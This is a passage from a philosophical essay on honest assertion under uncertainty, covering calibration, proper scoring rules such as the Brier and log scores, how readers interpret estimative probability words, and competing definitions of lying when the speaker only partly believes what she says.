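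So a weakly held belief can be enough for an honest flat assertion, provided the setting makes it clear that the speaker is offering a best guess. This may be clear because nobody could know the answer yet, or because the speaker has just said he doesn't know. Neither is true in Ana's case. Neighbours often know opening hours, so hers can't tell whether she is guessing. The formula would let her say "It's open" once *J* passed about 1.6, but her neighbour can't see what value she is using.

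Mandelkern and Dorst discuss a similar case, in which someone who badly needs to deposit a cheque asks whether the bank is open. They agree that a speaker who isn't sure shouldn't say "It's open", though she may say "I think it's open". In their view, she lets the hearer know that she doesn't know by saying "I think", whereas "It's open" doesn't settle whether she knows. A hearer in a hurry is likely to assume that she does, and Ana can prevent this by adding two words.

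### How defenders of strong norms reply

In *Two More for the Knowledge Account of Assertion*, Benton (2011) draws on Slote's view that flat assertions represent the speaker as knowing. He concludes that someone who realises she has only a reasonable belief shouldn't assert it flatly. A defender of this view can say that the rule doesn't apply to Tom's remark before the race, because it is a prediction and not an assertion.

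Mandelkern and Dorst answer that this helps only if something other than the strength of their rules distinguishes predictions from assertions. Tom is guessing by Marsili's test, since he can dismiss the question "Do you really know that?", but that test is also about what the rules require of him. To this extent the two sides disagree about what the word "assertion" means. Both can accept that Tom was honest with Nell before the race and that the tipster was dishonest with the novice.

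They still disagree about what a hearer may assume when the setting gives no clue. Ana needs to hedge if flat sentences normally signal knowledge, but if they signal only weak belief, her neighbour needs to ask whether she is sure. People who can't answer a question often say "I don't know, but my guess is that he'll bring Indian". This favours Benton's side, because they would have little reason to add the hedge if "He'll bring Indian" normally conveyed only a guess.

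## Calibrated confidence and the words that express it

The belief and certainty standards both allow a speaker to assert something flatly once she is sure enough of it, but they differ on how sure she must be. The calibrated-confidence standard has no single threshold. It requires her to convey exactly as much confidence as she has, and to have as much confidence as her evidence supports.

The first requirement belongs to what Bernard Williams called Sincerity and the second to Accuracy. A speaker who breaks only the second is usually mistaken rather than dishonest. Her listeners still need her to meet both, because a sincere report of misplaced confidence can mislead them as badly as a lie.

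### Three matches

A listener can rely on a speaker's "80%" only if three conditions are met. The speaker's credences must match how often she is right (calibration), her words must match her credence (faithful expression), and the listener must understand her words as she means them. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold.

Over the years Olga, a vet, tells a hundred owners that she is 90% sure their dog will recover. She means it and they understand her, but only 60 of the dogs recover. Olga is sincere but overconfident. If she then counts her cases and lowers her confidence to 60%, but keeps saying 90% because it comforts people, she is no longer honest.

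A surveyor with the opposite failing is well calibrated but insincere. Damp turns up in about 30% of the houses to which he privately gives a 30% chance of it. But he tells buyers of these houses that the chance is 5%, because estate agents stop recommending surveyors who lose them sales.

Suppose Ana says there's "a good chance" that the pharmacy is open, meaning about 80%. Her neighbour's parents used to say "a good chance" when they wanted to be kind about hopeless plans, so he takes her to mean about 40% and stays at home. Ana hasn't been dishonest, but if she knew how he takes the phrase, she couldn't honestly use it with him.

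Calibration only roughly indicates whether someone's confidence fits their evidence. Suppose a man answers equal numbers of questions about pharmacies and bakeries, always with 80% confidence, and gets 70% of the pharmacy questions and 90% of the bakery questions right. He is perfectly calibrated overall, but he seems overconfident about pharmacies and underconfident about bakeries.

### Why reporting one's true credence scores best

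A bad scheme for grading forecasts can tempt a forecaster to say something other than what he thinks. Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score for weather forecasts that was meant to avoid this. In its modern form for yes-or-no questions, the penalty for reporting a probability *h* is (*h* − *x*)², where *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. (Brier added together the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his figures are twice as large.)

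Suppose a speaker has credence *c* in a claim and reports *h*. By her own lights there is a chance *c* that the penalty will be (1 − *h*)², and a chance 1 − *c* that it will be *h*². Her expected penalty is therefore

*c*(1 − *h*)² + (1 − *c*)*h*² = *h*² − 2*ch* + *c* = (*h* − *c*)² + *c*(1 − *c*).

Her report doesn't affect the second term, *c*(1 − *c*), which comes from her own uncertainty. The first term is zero when *h* = *c* and positive otherwise, so she expects the lowest penalty if she reports exactly her credence.

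For Ana, *c* is 0.8, so the second term is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The table shows what she should expect from different reports.

| Ana's report | Penalty if open | Penalty if closed | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | **0.16** |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Statisticians call a score "proper" if a speaker expects to do best by reporting her true credence. Some natural-looking scores aren't proper. If the penalty were the distance between *h* and *x* rather than its square, Ana would expect a penalty of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 from reporting 80% and only 0.2 from reporting 100%, so she would do best by pretending to be certain.

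MacKay (2025) explains in *Who has the best probabilities?* that there are infinitely many proper scores. One of them, the log score, depends only on the logarithm of the probability the speaker gave to what happened. Someone who reports 100% and is wrong gets an infinite penalty, so nobody with any doubt should report 100%. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and its rival Metaculus uses the log score.

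This mathematics gives a reason for sincerity only to people who want a low expected penalty. MacKay's mathematics department runs football prediction tournaments, and he points out that a winner-takes-all prize would spoil them. A player in second place who gives a team a 55% chance might do better to report 100% and hope to overtake the leader. MacKay himself, when he was leading with a few games to go, submitted much more cautious probabilities than the ones he had calculated, so as not to lose. Olga's comforting figures and the surveyor's 5% have similar causes. A proper score can remove one temptation to misreport, but it doesn't explain why misreporting is wrong. (Some philosophers use expected inaccuracy to define lying itself.)

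### Calibration without information

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and tell people very little. If it rains on 30 days out of 100, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning matches the overall frequency, but his forecasts don't help people decide which days to take an umbrella.

Suppose a second forecaster says "90%" on 20 of those days, 18 of which turn out wet, and "15%" on the other 80, 12 of which turn out wet. She is perfectly calibrated too. To see how the Brier score separates the two forecasters, group the forecasts by the probability given. For each group, let *q* be that probability, *r* the fraction of those days on which it rained, and *w* the group's share of all the days. If *f* is the overall frequency of rain, then

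average penalty = *f*(1 − *f*) − Σ*w*(*r* − *f*)² + Σ*w*(*q* − *r*)².

MacKay calls the three terms uncertainty, resolution and reliability. Uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for both forecasters. Reliability, despite its name, measures miscalibration, and it is zero for both. The first forecaster's resolution is also zero because he has only one group, so his average penalty is 0.21. The second has a resolution of 0.2 × 0.6² + 0.8 × 0.15² = 0.09, which lowers her average penalty to 0.12.

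Brier gave a similar example with real forecasts. It rained on 3 of 10 occasions, and the forecaster scored 0.19 on Brier's doubled scale, whereas a forecast of 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Brier also warned that a good match between forecasts and frequencies doesn't show how useful the forecasts are. He thought the most useful forecasts were generally those near 0 or 100%.

Whether the first forecaster is honest depends on what he knows. If he has no idea how one day differs from another, he is being honest when he says "30%". But if he has seen a storm front on the radar and still says "30%", he conveys much less confidence than he has, even though his published record is flawless.

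A forecaster could even improve his calibration by lying. Suppose he has said "80%" nine times and been right eight times. If he now says "80%" about something he is sure is false, he will have been right exactly eight times out of ten. The Brier score gives him no reason to do this, since the penalty would be 0.64 for the false report and zero for an honest "0%".

### Asserting that something is probably so

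When Ana tells her neighbour that the pharmacy is "probably open", it may be unclear what she is claiming, because she hasn't said whether it is open or closed. Moss (2018) argues that people can still know such things, because credences can be knowledge just as full beliefs can. For instance, a 0.4 credence that it is raining may amount to knowledge.

Easwaran (2018) explains how this works in a review of Moss's book, *Probabilistic Knowledge*. Many philosophers treat the content of an assertion as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Moss treats it as a set of probability assignments. The content of "It's probably open" contains every assignment that gives the pharmacy a better than even chance of being open. Ana believes that content if her own credences are one of those assignments, and they are, because her credence that the pharmacy is open is 0.8.

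A person can also know that a restaurant is probably to the left without knowing that it is to the left. That knowledge would explain why turning right would be irrational. But knowledge requires truth, and the restaurant may in fact be to the right. Moss denies that "probably" describes an objective probability. She keeps the truth requirement by adopting a form of expressivism, roughly the view that calling "It's probably to the left" true expresses one's own credence instead of describing a further fact. This may imply that a friend who can see the restaurant on the right should deny that the first person knew it was probably on the left, however good her evidence was. That is hard to accept, though no odder than saying that someone didn't know the time because her normally reliable watch had stopped.

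If Moss is right, a speaker who hedges still needs evidence. The traveller with a hunch about the last bus doesn't know that it leaves at eleven, and he wouldn't know that it probably leaves at eleven either. Saying "probably" might express his confidence accurately, but he would still lack evidence for being that confident.

### How "I think" and "I believe" weaken a claim

When Ana answers her neighbour's question about the pharmacy with "I think it's open", she is making a hedged claim about the pharmacy. Lauffer, in *A Defense of Knowledge Norm Parity*, compares two conversations. If someone asks "What was the talk about?", the answer "I believe that the talk was about population ethics" is a hedged claim about the talk. If the question is "What do you believe the talk was about?", the same answer only reports the speaker's belief. Lauffer thinks that "I believe" means the same in both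 and that the context makes it a hedge in the first.

In *On Believing and Being Convinced*, Silva describes how a hearer could infer the speaker's doubts from such words. Anyone who is certain that *p* also thinks that *p*, so "I think it's open" would be true even if Ana were certain. But the philosopher Paul Grice observed that hearers expect speakers to give as much relevant information as they can. If Ana were certain, she could have said so. The neighbour therefore concludes that she isn't, and that her evidence is probably not very strong.

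Speakers can therefore mislead people by hedging. Suppose a manager has already signed the papers to close a factory. When a worker asks about the rumours, the manager answers, "I think they may be considering it." She does think so, and is certain that she does, so her answer meets both the belief and certainty standards if they apply only to what she literally asserts. But it fails the calibrated-confidence standard because it conveys far less confidence than she has. That standard doesn't oblige her to answer, so she could have kept the secret honestly by saying that she couldn't discuss it.

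Speakers can also hedge to show what kind of evidence they have. In one of Lauffer's examples, a doctor hears from her assistant that a patient has pancreatic cancer. She may know that it's true, but she isn't in a position to tell him so flatly until she has looked at his charts. "I believe so, but I haven't looked at your charts" would be honest even if she had little doubt. If she gave only a percentage, he wouldn't learn that she hasn't checked, which is what he most needs to hear.

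### How differently people read probability words

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he gave his own odds as about 65/35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was startled, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording, and found that their odds ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

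They could all have been sincere, since each had chosen words that seemed to fit his own view, but the words hid their disagreement. Once Kent had heard the chairman's reaction, he could no longer write "serious possibility" for that reader in good faith. He proposed a five-step scale on which "almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" about 75% and "probably not" about 30%, each with a margin on either side.

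In a later survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers to put numbers on such words. The table gives the analysts' most common reading of some of the words, and the share of analysts who came within 10 percentage points of it.

| Expression | Most common reading | Share within 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| will | 100% | 91% |
| almost certainly | 90% | 99% |
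| probably | 75% | 90% |
| believe | 70% | 55% |
| serious possibility | 60% | 49% |
| may | 50% | 73% |
| possibly | 50% | 53% |

"Probably" is a much clearer hedge than "believe", at least among analysts. "Serious possibility" still meant anything from 25% to 95%. Policy officers tended to read the words as weaker than analysts did. Analysts most often put "highly likely" at 90%, while policy officers most often put it at 80%.

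Nearly all of Wark's respondents took "will" to mean 90% or more, even though Mandelkern and Dorst think that people often make flat assertions about the future with little confidence. *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates* (Kesselman, 2008) found that "will" was the most popular estimative word in those documents, with over 700 uses since the 1950s. If Wark's readers are typical of the audience, an analyst who writes "will" at 70% confidence overstates his case, although Tom's friends at the racecourse might take the same word as a guess.

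The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes definitions of its terms, but readers still misunderstand them. The IPCC defines a "very unlikely" claim as one with less than a 10% chance of being true. Yet members of the public put the chance at 41% on average, according to Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014). That average may not show how most readers understood the phrase, since it would also be 41% if a third of them took the phrase to mean its opposite and answered 95%, and the rest answered 14%. Still, David Budescu and his colleagues found the same kind of confusion in an American university community, in a national American sample and in 25 samples from 24 countries.

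The European Food Safety Authority's (EFSA) *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes a tendency to read terms for high probabilities as lower than intended and terms for low probabilities as higher. Some people even put the terms in the wrong order. Official scales also define the terms differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 66–100% for the IPCC, 66–90% for EFSA and 60–90% for NATO. A claim judged 95% probable is therefore "likely" in an IPCC report, but the word would understate it in an EFSA report.

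Readers interpret probability words more accurately when the numbers appear next to them. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people sentences from American intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. They measured how far each answer overlapped with the official range. For example, an answer of 1–15% and an official range of 5–20% share 10 points out of a total span of 19, an overlap of about 53%. The average overlap was 32% for people who saw only the words and 66% for people who saw the range in brackets after them. Supplying the ranges through a link or a pop-up didn't help much, perhaps because readers seldom look. In one of Budescu's studies, people opened the linked table only one time in eight.

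Numbers don't determine everything that listeners infer, though. *How the UN's language around climate change risks is 'eroding' public trust* (2025) describes a University of Essex survey of more than 4,000 people in the UK, in which some of the IPCC's wording made scientists seem "divided". A reader who infers division from a probability word has misunderstood the IPCC, even if he gets the percentage right.

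### False precision, unstable confidence and clutter

Even if numbers are clearer, honest speakers may have reason not to use them every time, because a number can suggest more precision than the speaker has. One of Kent's colleagues had some reason to complain that he was trying to give language a "bogus precision". If Ana says "There's a 78% chance that it's open", her neighbour may think she worked it out from records.

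She can avoid this by rounding, which barely affects her expected score. Under the Brier score, reporting 80% with a credence of 0.78 adds only 0.02² = 0.0004 to her expected penalty, and rounding to the nearest 10% never adds more than 0.05² = 0.0025. (Rounding a small risk of disaster down to zero is more serious, and could bring an infinite penalty under the log score.) She can also give her grounds: "About 80%, but I'm going by a sign I saw last spring." Her neighbour then learns how easily new evidence would change her mind, which the number alone doesn't show. Precise numbers needn't be bogus in practice either. The CIA's review of *War and Chance* reports that Canadian intelligence analysts experimented with numerical probabilities "to great effect".

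A harder objection is that Ana may not have a credence as definite as 0.8. Her confidence might be 75% when she pictures the sign and 85% when she remembers buying plasters one Sunday, which leaves no exact figure for her words to match. But "probably" would fit anywhere in that range, so vague words can be more faithful than numbers when the speaker's confidence is vague. Moss suggests that imprecise credences might represent people's states of mind better, and they would allow for this. If Ana's confidence swings between 30% and 90% depending on her mood, even "probably" would be too strong, and she should say that she can't make up her mind. Kent reserved the bare word "possible" for such cases, where something matters but nobody can put odds on it.

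Constant hedging would also be tiresome. Kent admitted that using only the expressions on his chart would have imposed "intolerable restraints upon the prose". But that doesn't entitle speakers to leave out their doubts whenever they like. In *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, Brown quotes the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who called ignoring uncertainty in forecasts "an extreme form of inconsistency". A sensible compromise is to express doubts that could change what the listener does and cover the rest with a general warning, as Rosa did in her preface.

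### Hedging to escape blame

People also hedge to protect themselves. Kent describes analysts who look for an expression that conveys a definite meaning without making them responsible for it. An analyst who calls an attack a "serious possibility" can say that he gave a warning if it comes, or that he only called it possible if it doesn't. Words such as "apparently" and "reportedly" are just as convenient, because a writer can use them without saying who finds the claim plausible or why.

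A standard of calibrated confidence permits hedges, but it forbids conveying too little confidence as firmly as it forbids conveying too much. An analyst who is 95% sure of an attack and writes that it "may" happen misleads his readers if they take "may" to mean about 50%. The Brier score also penalizes such caution. Reporting 50% earns a penalty of 0.25 whatever happens, while an analyst who reports his true 95% expects a penalty of only 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475.

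The score can't be applied to "may" until the writer and his readers agree on a number for it, however. This is a good reason for people who give important advice to use numbers or a fixed scale. Even then, if Ana says "80%" and the pharmacy is closed, she can fairly point out that she left a 20% chance of that. Only a long record can show whether she uses such remarks as an excuse. (Researchers test the calibration of language models on large sets of questions for the same reason.)

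A cautious speaker isn't always evasive. A junior analyst who writes "may" because he can't decide between 30% and 70% has expressed his state of mind well. He would be evasive if he had made up his mind and used "may" to hide it.

### The need for flat assertions

Speaking only in probabilities would be impractical in everyday life. When a passenger asks whether a bus goes to the hospital, "Yes" is a more helpful answer than "99.8%", which might also alarm the passenger.

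Moss's account of "loose speech" suggests how a flat answer can be faithful without complete certainty. When people say that a meeting starts at 3:00, they mean close enough to 3:00 for present purposes. Similarly, according to Easwaran, someone may say that he knows Paris is the largest city in Europe although he can't quite rule out London. Strictly speaking, his credences should rule London out, but they come close enough. He can tighten the claim by saying that he knows it "for sure", but to loosen it further he has to make a different claim, such as that Paris is probably the largest.

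The bus driver's "Yes" is close enough to what he thinks. If the passenger takes it as complete certainty, the driver has overstated his confidence by 0.2 percentage points, whereas Ana would overstate hers by 20 points if she said "It's open" and her neighbour took it the same way. How much overstatement is acceptable depends on what the listener will do with the answer. Someone who needs insulin can tolerate less overstatement than someone who wants chewing gum.

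Kent's essay opens with a briefing officer who makes this kind of distinction. The officer says flatly that there is a new airfield, because aerial photographs show it. He says that it is "almost certainly" a military airfield, because the evidence for that is strong but circumstantial. Kent puts the probability that it is military at about 90% and thinks that is too low to justify a flat assertion. For an audience like the officer's, the calibrated-confidence standard allows flat assertions in much the same cases as a certainty standard with ordinary thresholds. At the racecourse, where everyone takes "It will be Bluebell" as a guess, the calibrated-confidence standard allows Tom to say it when he is only 40% confident. If he had learned that the other horses were lame and was 95% sure, the same words would convey less confidence than he had.

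## Lying about what one only partly believes

A speaker who conveys more confidence than she has misrepresents her state of mind, but whether she is lying is a separate question. The traditional definition of lying is of little help here, because its only test is whether she believes that what she says is false.

Suppose Viktor is selling a boat, and a buyer asks whether the engine has been overhauled. Viktor vaguely remembers the previous owner mentioning some work, but he has no bill for it, and he puts the chance of an overhaul at 25%. He answers flatly, "Yes, it has." He doesn't believe this, but he isn't convinced that it's false either. If a liar must be convinced that his statement is false, Viktor hasn't lied, but it seems that he has.

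### More likely false than true

The philosopher Thomas Carson suggested two ways of closing this gap, and Marsili (2014) rejects both in *Lying as a scalar phenomenon*. Carson's stricter condition is that a liar believes his statement is false or probably false. This covers Viktor but not Niels, whose friend Erwin asks whether his cat is dead. Niels thinks there is a 60% chance that it is, but says "No". If "probably" means about 75%, Niels doesn't think his answer is probably false, yet he has told Erwin the opposite of what he is inclined to think.

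Carson's weaker condition is that a liar doesn't believe his statement to be true. This covers Niels, but also Nick, a politician who doesn't know what "LGBT" stands for and tells a journalist that LGBT rights are of central importance to his party. Nick has no idea whether that is true. Marsili thinks Nick is bullshitting, not lying.

Marsili's own condition is that a liar must think his statement more likely to be false than true, which Niels does and Nick doesn't. The speaker's credence in what he asserts must therefore be below 0.5, although Marsili doubts that anyone can notice the difference between 0.49 and 0.51.

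This may depart less from tradition than it seems to. If Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre are right that belief is weak, Viktor believes the engine has not had an overhaul, since he thinks that likely. He would then already be a liar under the traditional definition.

### Leaving the hearer worse off

Krauss (2017), in *Lying, risk and accuracy*, argues that liars are blameworthy because they expect to make someone's credence less accurate, and people need accurate credences to get what they want. A speaker who denies something she thinks 60% likely imposes the same kind of risk as one who denies something she firmly believes, but less of it. Krauss compares the traditional definition of lying to a definition of theft that covers only property worth at least $100, even though taking $40 is the same sort of wrong.

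He thinks Marsili's condition also leaves out cases that should be classed with lies. A speaker with a credence of 0.51 in a claim might assert it flatly to a hearer with a credence of 0.5, expecting the hearer to move to 0.8. By Marsili's condition she isn't lying, because she thinks the claim slightly more likely true than false. But the hearer's credence was almost the same as hers, and she has moved it much further from her own.

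Krauss therefore proposes that a speaker lies only if, judging by her own credence, she expects a hearer who trusts her to end up with a less accurate credence in what she asserts. Krauss leaves open whether a liar must also intend to deceive.

In the 2026 conference paper *Gradual Lies*, Jung treats lying as a matter of degree instead of looking for a dividing line. Jung defines the degree of a lie as the strength of the assertion minus the strength of the belief. Phrases such as "I swear" and "definitely" strengthen an assertion, while "I think" weakens it.

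### Four versions of Viktor

Suppose the buyer thought an overhaul as likely as not, and Viktor expects "Yes, it has" to raise the buyer's credence from 0.5 to 0.9. At 0.5, the buyer's Brier penalty is 0.25 whatever the truth is. At 0.9, if Viktor's credence is *c*, he expects the buyer's penalty to be

(0.9 − *c*)² + *c*(1 − *c*) = 0.81 − 0.8*c*.

The expected change is therefore 0.56 − 0.8*c*, and Viktor meets Krauss's condition if this is above zero. The last column assumes that a flat assertion has the maximum strength of 1.

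| Viktor's credence in his answer | A lie by Marsili's condition? | Expected change in the buyer's penalty | Meets Krauss's condition? | Degree of lie (Jung) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Yes | +0.36 | Yes | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | Yes | +0.24 | Yes | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | No | +0.08 | Yes | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | No | −0.08 | No | 0.2 |

Marsili and Krauss disagree about whether Viktor lies when his credence is 0.6. He thinks the engine has probably been overhauled, and he says that it has. But his claim moves the buyer's credence from 0.1 away from his own to 0.3 away, so he expects to have made the buyer less accurate.

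Krauss assumes that a credence becomes more accurate as it approaches the truth, and that rational people expect their own credences to be more accurate than any others. He doesn't use the Brier score or any other particular measure. Without the second assumption, the penalty could simply be the distance from the truth, and Viktor at 0.6 would expect the buyer's penalty to fall from 0.5 to 0.42. Whenever an assertion raises the hearer's credence, this measure makes Krauss's condition equivalent to Marsili's, which is that the speaker's credence is below 0.5. But people could lower their expected penalty under this measure by pretending to be certain, which conflicts with Krauss's second assumption.

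The log score gives the same result as the Brier score for all four Viktors, but its dividing line is about 73% instead of 70%, so the two scores give different results for a Viktor who is 72% confident. Krauss's condition has no definite boundary until someone chooses a score.

The boundary also depends on the hearer. With the Brier score, it lies halfway between the hearer's old credence and his new one. Suppose a second buyer has already heard about the overhaul from a friend, and Viktor's answer raises this buyer's credence from 0.8 to 0.95. The boundary is then 0.875. If Viktor's own credence is 0.8, he meets Krauss's condition with this buyer but not with the first, even though he said the same words with the same confidence to both.

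Krauss acknowledges that accuracy is also an imperfect guide to harm. If Ana's "It's open" moved her neighbour from 0.5 to complete certainty, she would expect his penalty for inaccuracy to fall, yet she might have sent him on the 26-minute trip, which isn't worth making when the chance of its being open is only 80%.

### Benton's cases and the purpose of a definition

*Lying, Accuracy, and Credence* (Benton 2018) gives three cases against Krauss, which we can adapt to Viktor. In the first, Viktor is certain the engine has never had an overhaul, and he knows the buyer is certain it has. If Viktor says "Yes, it has", he is clearly lying. But the buyer can't become any less accurate, so Viktor doesn't meet Krauss's condition.

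If only the buyer's credence changes, from 1 to 0.9, Viktor's answer can make the buyer slightly more confident, so Viktor now meets the condition. It is hard to see why that small change should decide whether Viktor is lying.

Finally, suppose Viktor and the buyer are both 80% confident that the engine has been overhauled. Viktor says that it has, expecting the buyer to become more confident. He is trying to tell the truth, but he expects to make the buyer less accurate. If the buyer moves from 80% to 100%, the expected penalty rises by 0.04. An outright lie that moved a buyer from 90% to 92% would do about as much damage. Benton objects that Krauss has to blame the truthful Viktor as much as the liar.

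Krauss could compare the hearer's new credence with the one he would have had after an honest answer. If a buyer is almost certain of the overhaul but open to correction, an honest "No" would have helped him, so the lie leaves him worse off. But this repair makes Benton's last case harder to handle. An honest "probably" would have left the buyer about 80% confident, so any flat answer that made him more confident would count as damage. Krauss's condition would then cover every overstatement that a hearer takes at face value.

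Krauss's condition can also exclude statements that look like lies. In his example, a speaker has a credence of 0.6 in a claim and knows that the hearer's is 0.9. She says the claim is false because she expects this to lower the hearer's credence to about 0.6. Krauss thinks most people wouldn't call this a lie, since she means to make the hearer more accurate. But it seems better to call it a well-meant lie, because she asserted something she thinks only 40% likely when she could have said "I'm not so sure".

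Marsili, in *Immoral lies and partial beliefs* (2022), replies to Krauss by asking what a definition of lying is for. For Marsili, it should first of all match what people ordinarily call lying, and explaining why lying is wrong is a separate task. He argues that Krauss can't skip the first task:

1. All lies are blameworthy in the same distinctive way.
2. Some lies don't meet Krauss's condition, as Benton's first case shows.
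3. So meeting Krauss's condition can't be what makes lies blameworthy in that way.

Krauss could reject the first premise, or say that he is designing a better concept for moral purposes. Marsili accepts that such a project makes sense but says it is different from defining lying. He thinks the speaker with a credence of 0.51 is a borderline case about whom people's intuitions are unclear. If forced to choose, he leans towards saying she isn't lying, because she thinks her claim is more likely true than false.

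Marsili ends by combining the two views. Every lie breaks a norm of sincerity, more seriously the more confident the speaker is that her statement is false. Most lies are also attempts to deceive, and these are worse the more epistemic damage the speaker expects. On this view, Viktor at 0.6 isn't a liar, but he can deserve the kind of blame Krauss describes. In *Lying, more or less*, Trpin, Dobrosovestnova and Götzendorfer similarly say that Krauss's overconfident speaker is misleading her hearer, or telling a "partial" truth if she doesn't intend to deceive.

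Their work also casts doubt on the idea that a lie is less harmful when the speaker is less sure it is false. They imagine a weatherman who thinks there is a 30% chance of rain but forecasts rain to keep the golf course empty. His forecast will come true about three times in ten, and he can blame the other days on the difficulty of forecasting. Trpin and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which a player tries to work out the bias of a coin while a magician makes misleading predictions about the tosses and the player adjusts her trust in him. In the long run, partial lies did more damage than outright lies, because outright lies destroy trust sooner. The simulations were exploratory, but they suggest that Jung's subtraction may be a poor measure of the harm a habitual liar does.

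### Lying with a hedge

Suppose Ana hears that the pharmacy has probably stopped opening on Sundays, and her credence that it is open falls to 0.2, but she still tells her neighbour "It's probably open." If "probably" is part of what she asserts, she has said that the pharmacy is more likely open than closed. She thinks this is false, so she is lying even on the traditional definition. If "probably" only expresses her confidence, she has asserted, less firmly, that the pharmacy is open. She thinks this is more likely false than true, so she is lying by Marsili's condition too.

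If her neighbour's confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.75, Ana expects his Brier penalty to rise by 0.55² − 0.3², or about 0.21, so she also meets Krauss's condition. If she had flatly said "It's open" and his confidence had risen to 0.9, the expected increase would have been 0.4. If "probably" has a strength of 0.75, Jung's subtraction gives 0.55 for the hedged lie and 0.8 for the flat one.

Hedged lies are a difficulty for the view that liars must represent themselves as knowing what they say. Someone who lies by saying "It's probably open" doesn't represent herself as knowing that it's open. A defender of the view could borrow Moss's idea that people can know that something is probably so, and say that the liar pretends to know that it's probably open.

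Weaker hedges are harder to classify. Marsili imagines Pablo, who is certain that it isn't raining in Madrid but tells Carmen, "Maybe it is raining in Madrid." Marsili thinks Pablo is misleading her without lying, because "maybe" is too weak to make an assertion. If Carmen complains, Pablo can say that he was only suggesting it. But if "maybe" has a strength of 0.5, Pablo's lie has a degree of 0.5 by Jung's subtraction, compared with 0.4 for Viktor, who answered flatly with 0.6 confidence. Whether or not "lie" is the right word, Jung seems closer to right about Pablo's honesty, because Pablo treated a possibility as open when he had ruled it out, and Carmen could fairly resent that.

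Hedges can also convey too little confidence. In *Lying and Certainty*, Marsili imagines a political leader, George, who thinks Iraq probably has weapons of mass destruction, with a credence of 0.75. He could overstate his confidence by saying "certainly" or understate it by saying "perhaps". If "certainly" conveys a credence of 1 and "perhaps" conveys 0.5, each differs from George's credence by 0.25. Marsili finds "certainly" more insincere because it commits George more strongly, while "perhaps" sounds prudent.

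Understating one's confidence isn't always prudent. The manager who had signed the papers to close his factory wasn't being prudent when he said that "they may be considering it". Jung's subtraction gives his answer a degree of lying of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and it is unclear what a negative degree would mean. Ignoring the minus sign would make George's two statements equally bad. Krauss's approach works better here. If a worker's credence that the factory will close falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the manager expects the worker's penalty to rise from 0.04 to 0.25.

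### Lies that attack certainty

Some liars don't want the hearer to believe what they say. In Marsili's example, Pietro has won a lottery and is about to post his ticket to claim the prize. Luca knows that Pietro has the right address but says he believes it's a different one. Luca wants Pietro to go to an internet café to check, so that he can steal the ticket in the meantime. If Pietro simply believed him, he would post the ticket to the wrong address, and Luca couldn't steal it.

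The philosopher Roy Sorensen calls such statements "knowledge-lies", because they are meant to stop someone from knowing the truth without making them believe a falsehood. Pietro still believes that his address is right, but a small loss of confidence has left him too unsure to act on it, which is enough for the theft. Sorensen concluded that Luca doesn't intend to deceive Pietro. Julia Staffel and Don Fallis replied that lowering someone's confidence in a truth is a way of deceiving them, and Krauss and Marsili agree. If Pietro's confidence falls from 99% to 85%, Luca expects Pietro's Brier penalty to rise from 0.0001 to 0.0225.

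Krstic (2017), in *Knowledge‐lies re‐examined*, describes a purer kind of knowledge-lie, meant to make the hearer stop trusting any testimony on the matter. For example, a witness tells a teacher which pupil broke a window, and ten of the pupil's friends then each say "I did it". They want the teacher to stop relying on what anyone says, including the witness, and none of them expects the teacher to believe their confession in particular.

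The friends are lying by Marsili's condition, since each is certain that his own confession is false. They can meet Krauss's condition too, because it depends on what would happen if the teacher trusted the speaker, not on whether the speaker expects to be trusted. This also weakens Jung's objection that Krauss can't count "bald-faced" lies, which the speaker expects nobody to believe, as lies. Krauss's condition excludes such a lie only if trusting the speaker would not make the hearer less accurate, as in Benton's first case.

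### Is overstating one's confidence a lie?

When Ana says "It's open" at 80% confidence, she isn't lying by the traditional definition or by Marsili's. Marsili calls George's unqualified assertion at 75% confidence inaccurate and perhaps misleading, but not a lie. He is nearly as lenient about stronger words. If Pablo has no idea whether it is raining in Madrid and says "It is definitely raining", Marsili would normally call this guessing or bullshit, though he allows that it might be a lie if "definitely" means that there is conclusive evidence. Ana is more clearly lying if her neighbour asks whether she is certain and she says "Yes, I'm certain", because she knows that this statement about herself is false.

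On Krauss's account, whether Ana's flat answer is a lie depends on what her neighbour thought before and how far it changes his view. She is blameworthy in the way liars are if she expects to make him less accurate. If she expects to make him more accurate, her answer is not a lie under Krauss's condition, even though she has overstated her confidence.

On Jung's account, Ana's answer is a lie of degree 0.2. But Jung also says that speakers almost never have a credence of 1. If flat assertions have a strength of 1, almost all of them are therefore lies to some degree, which is close to the result that made a strict certainty standard hard to accept. Giving flat assertions a strength of 0.9 would avoid this. Ana's answer would then be a lie of degree 0.1, and the bus driver who says "Yes" with 99.8% confidence wouldn't be lying at all.

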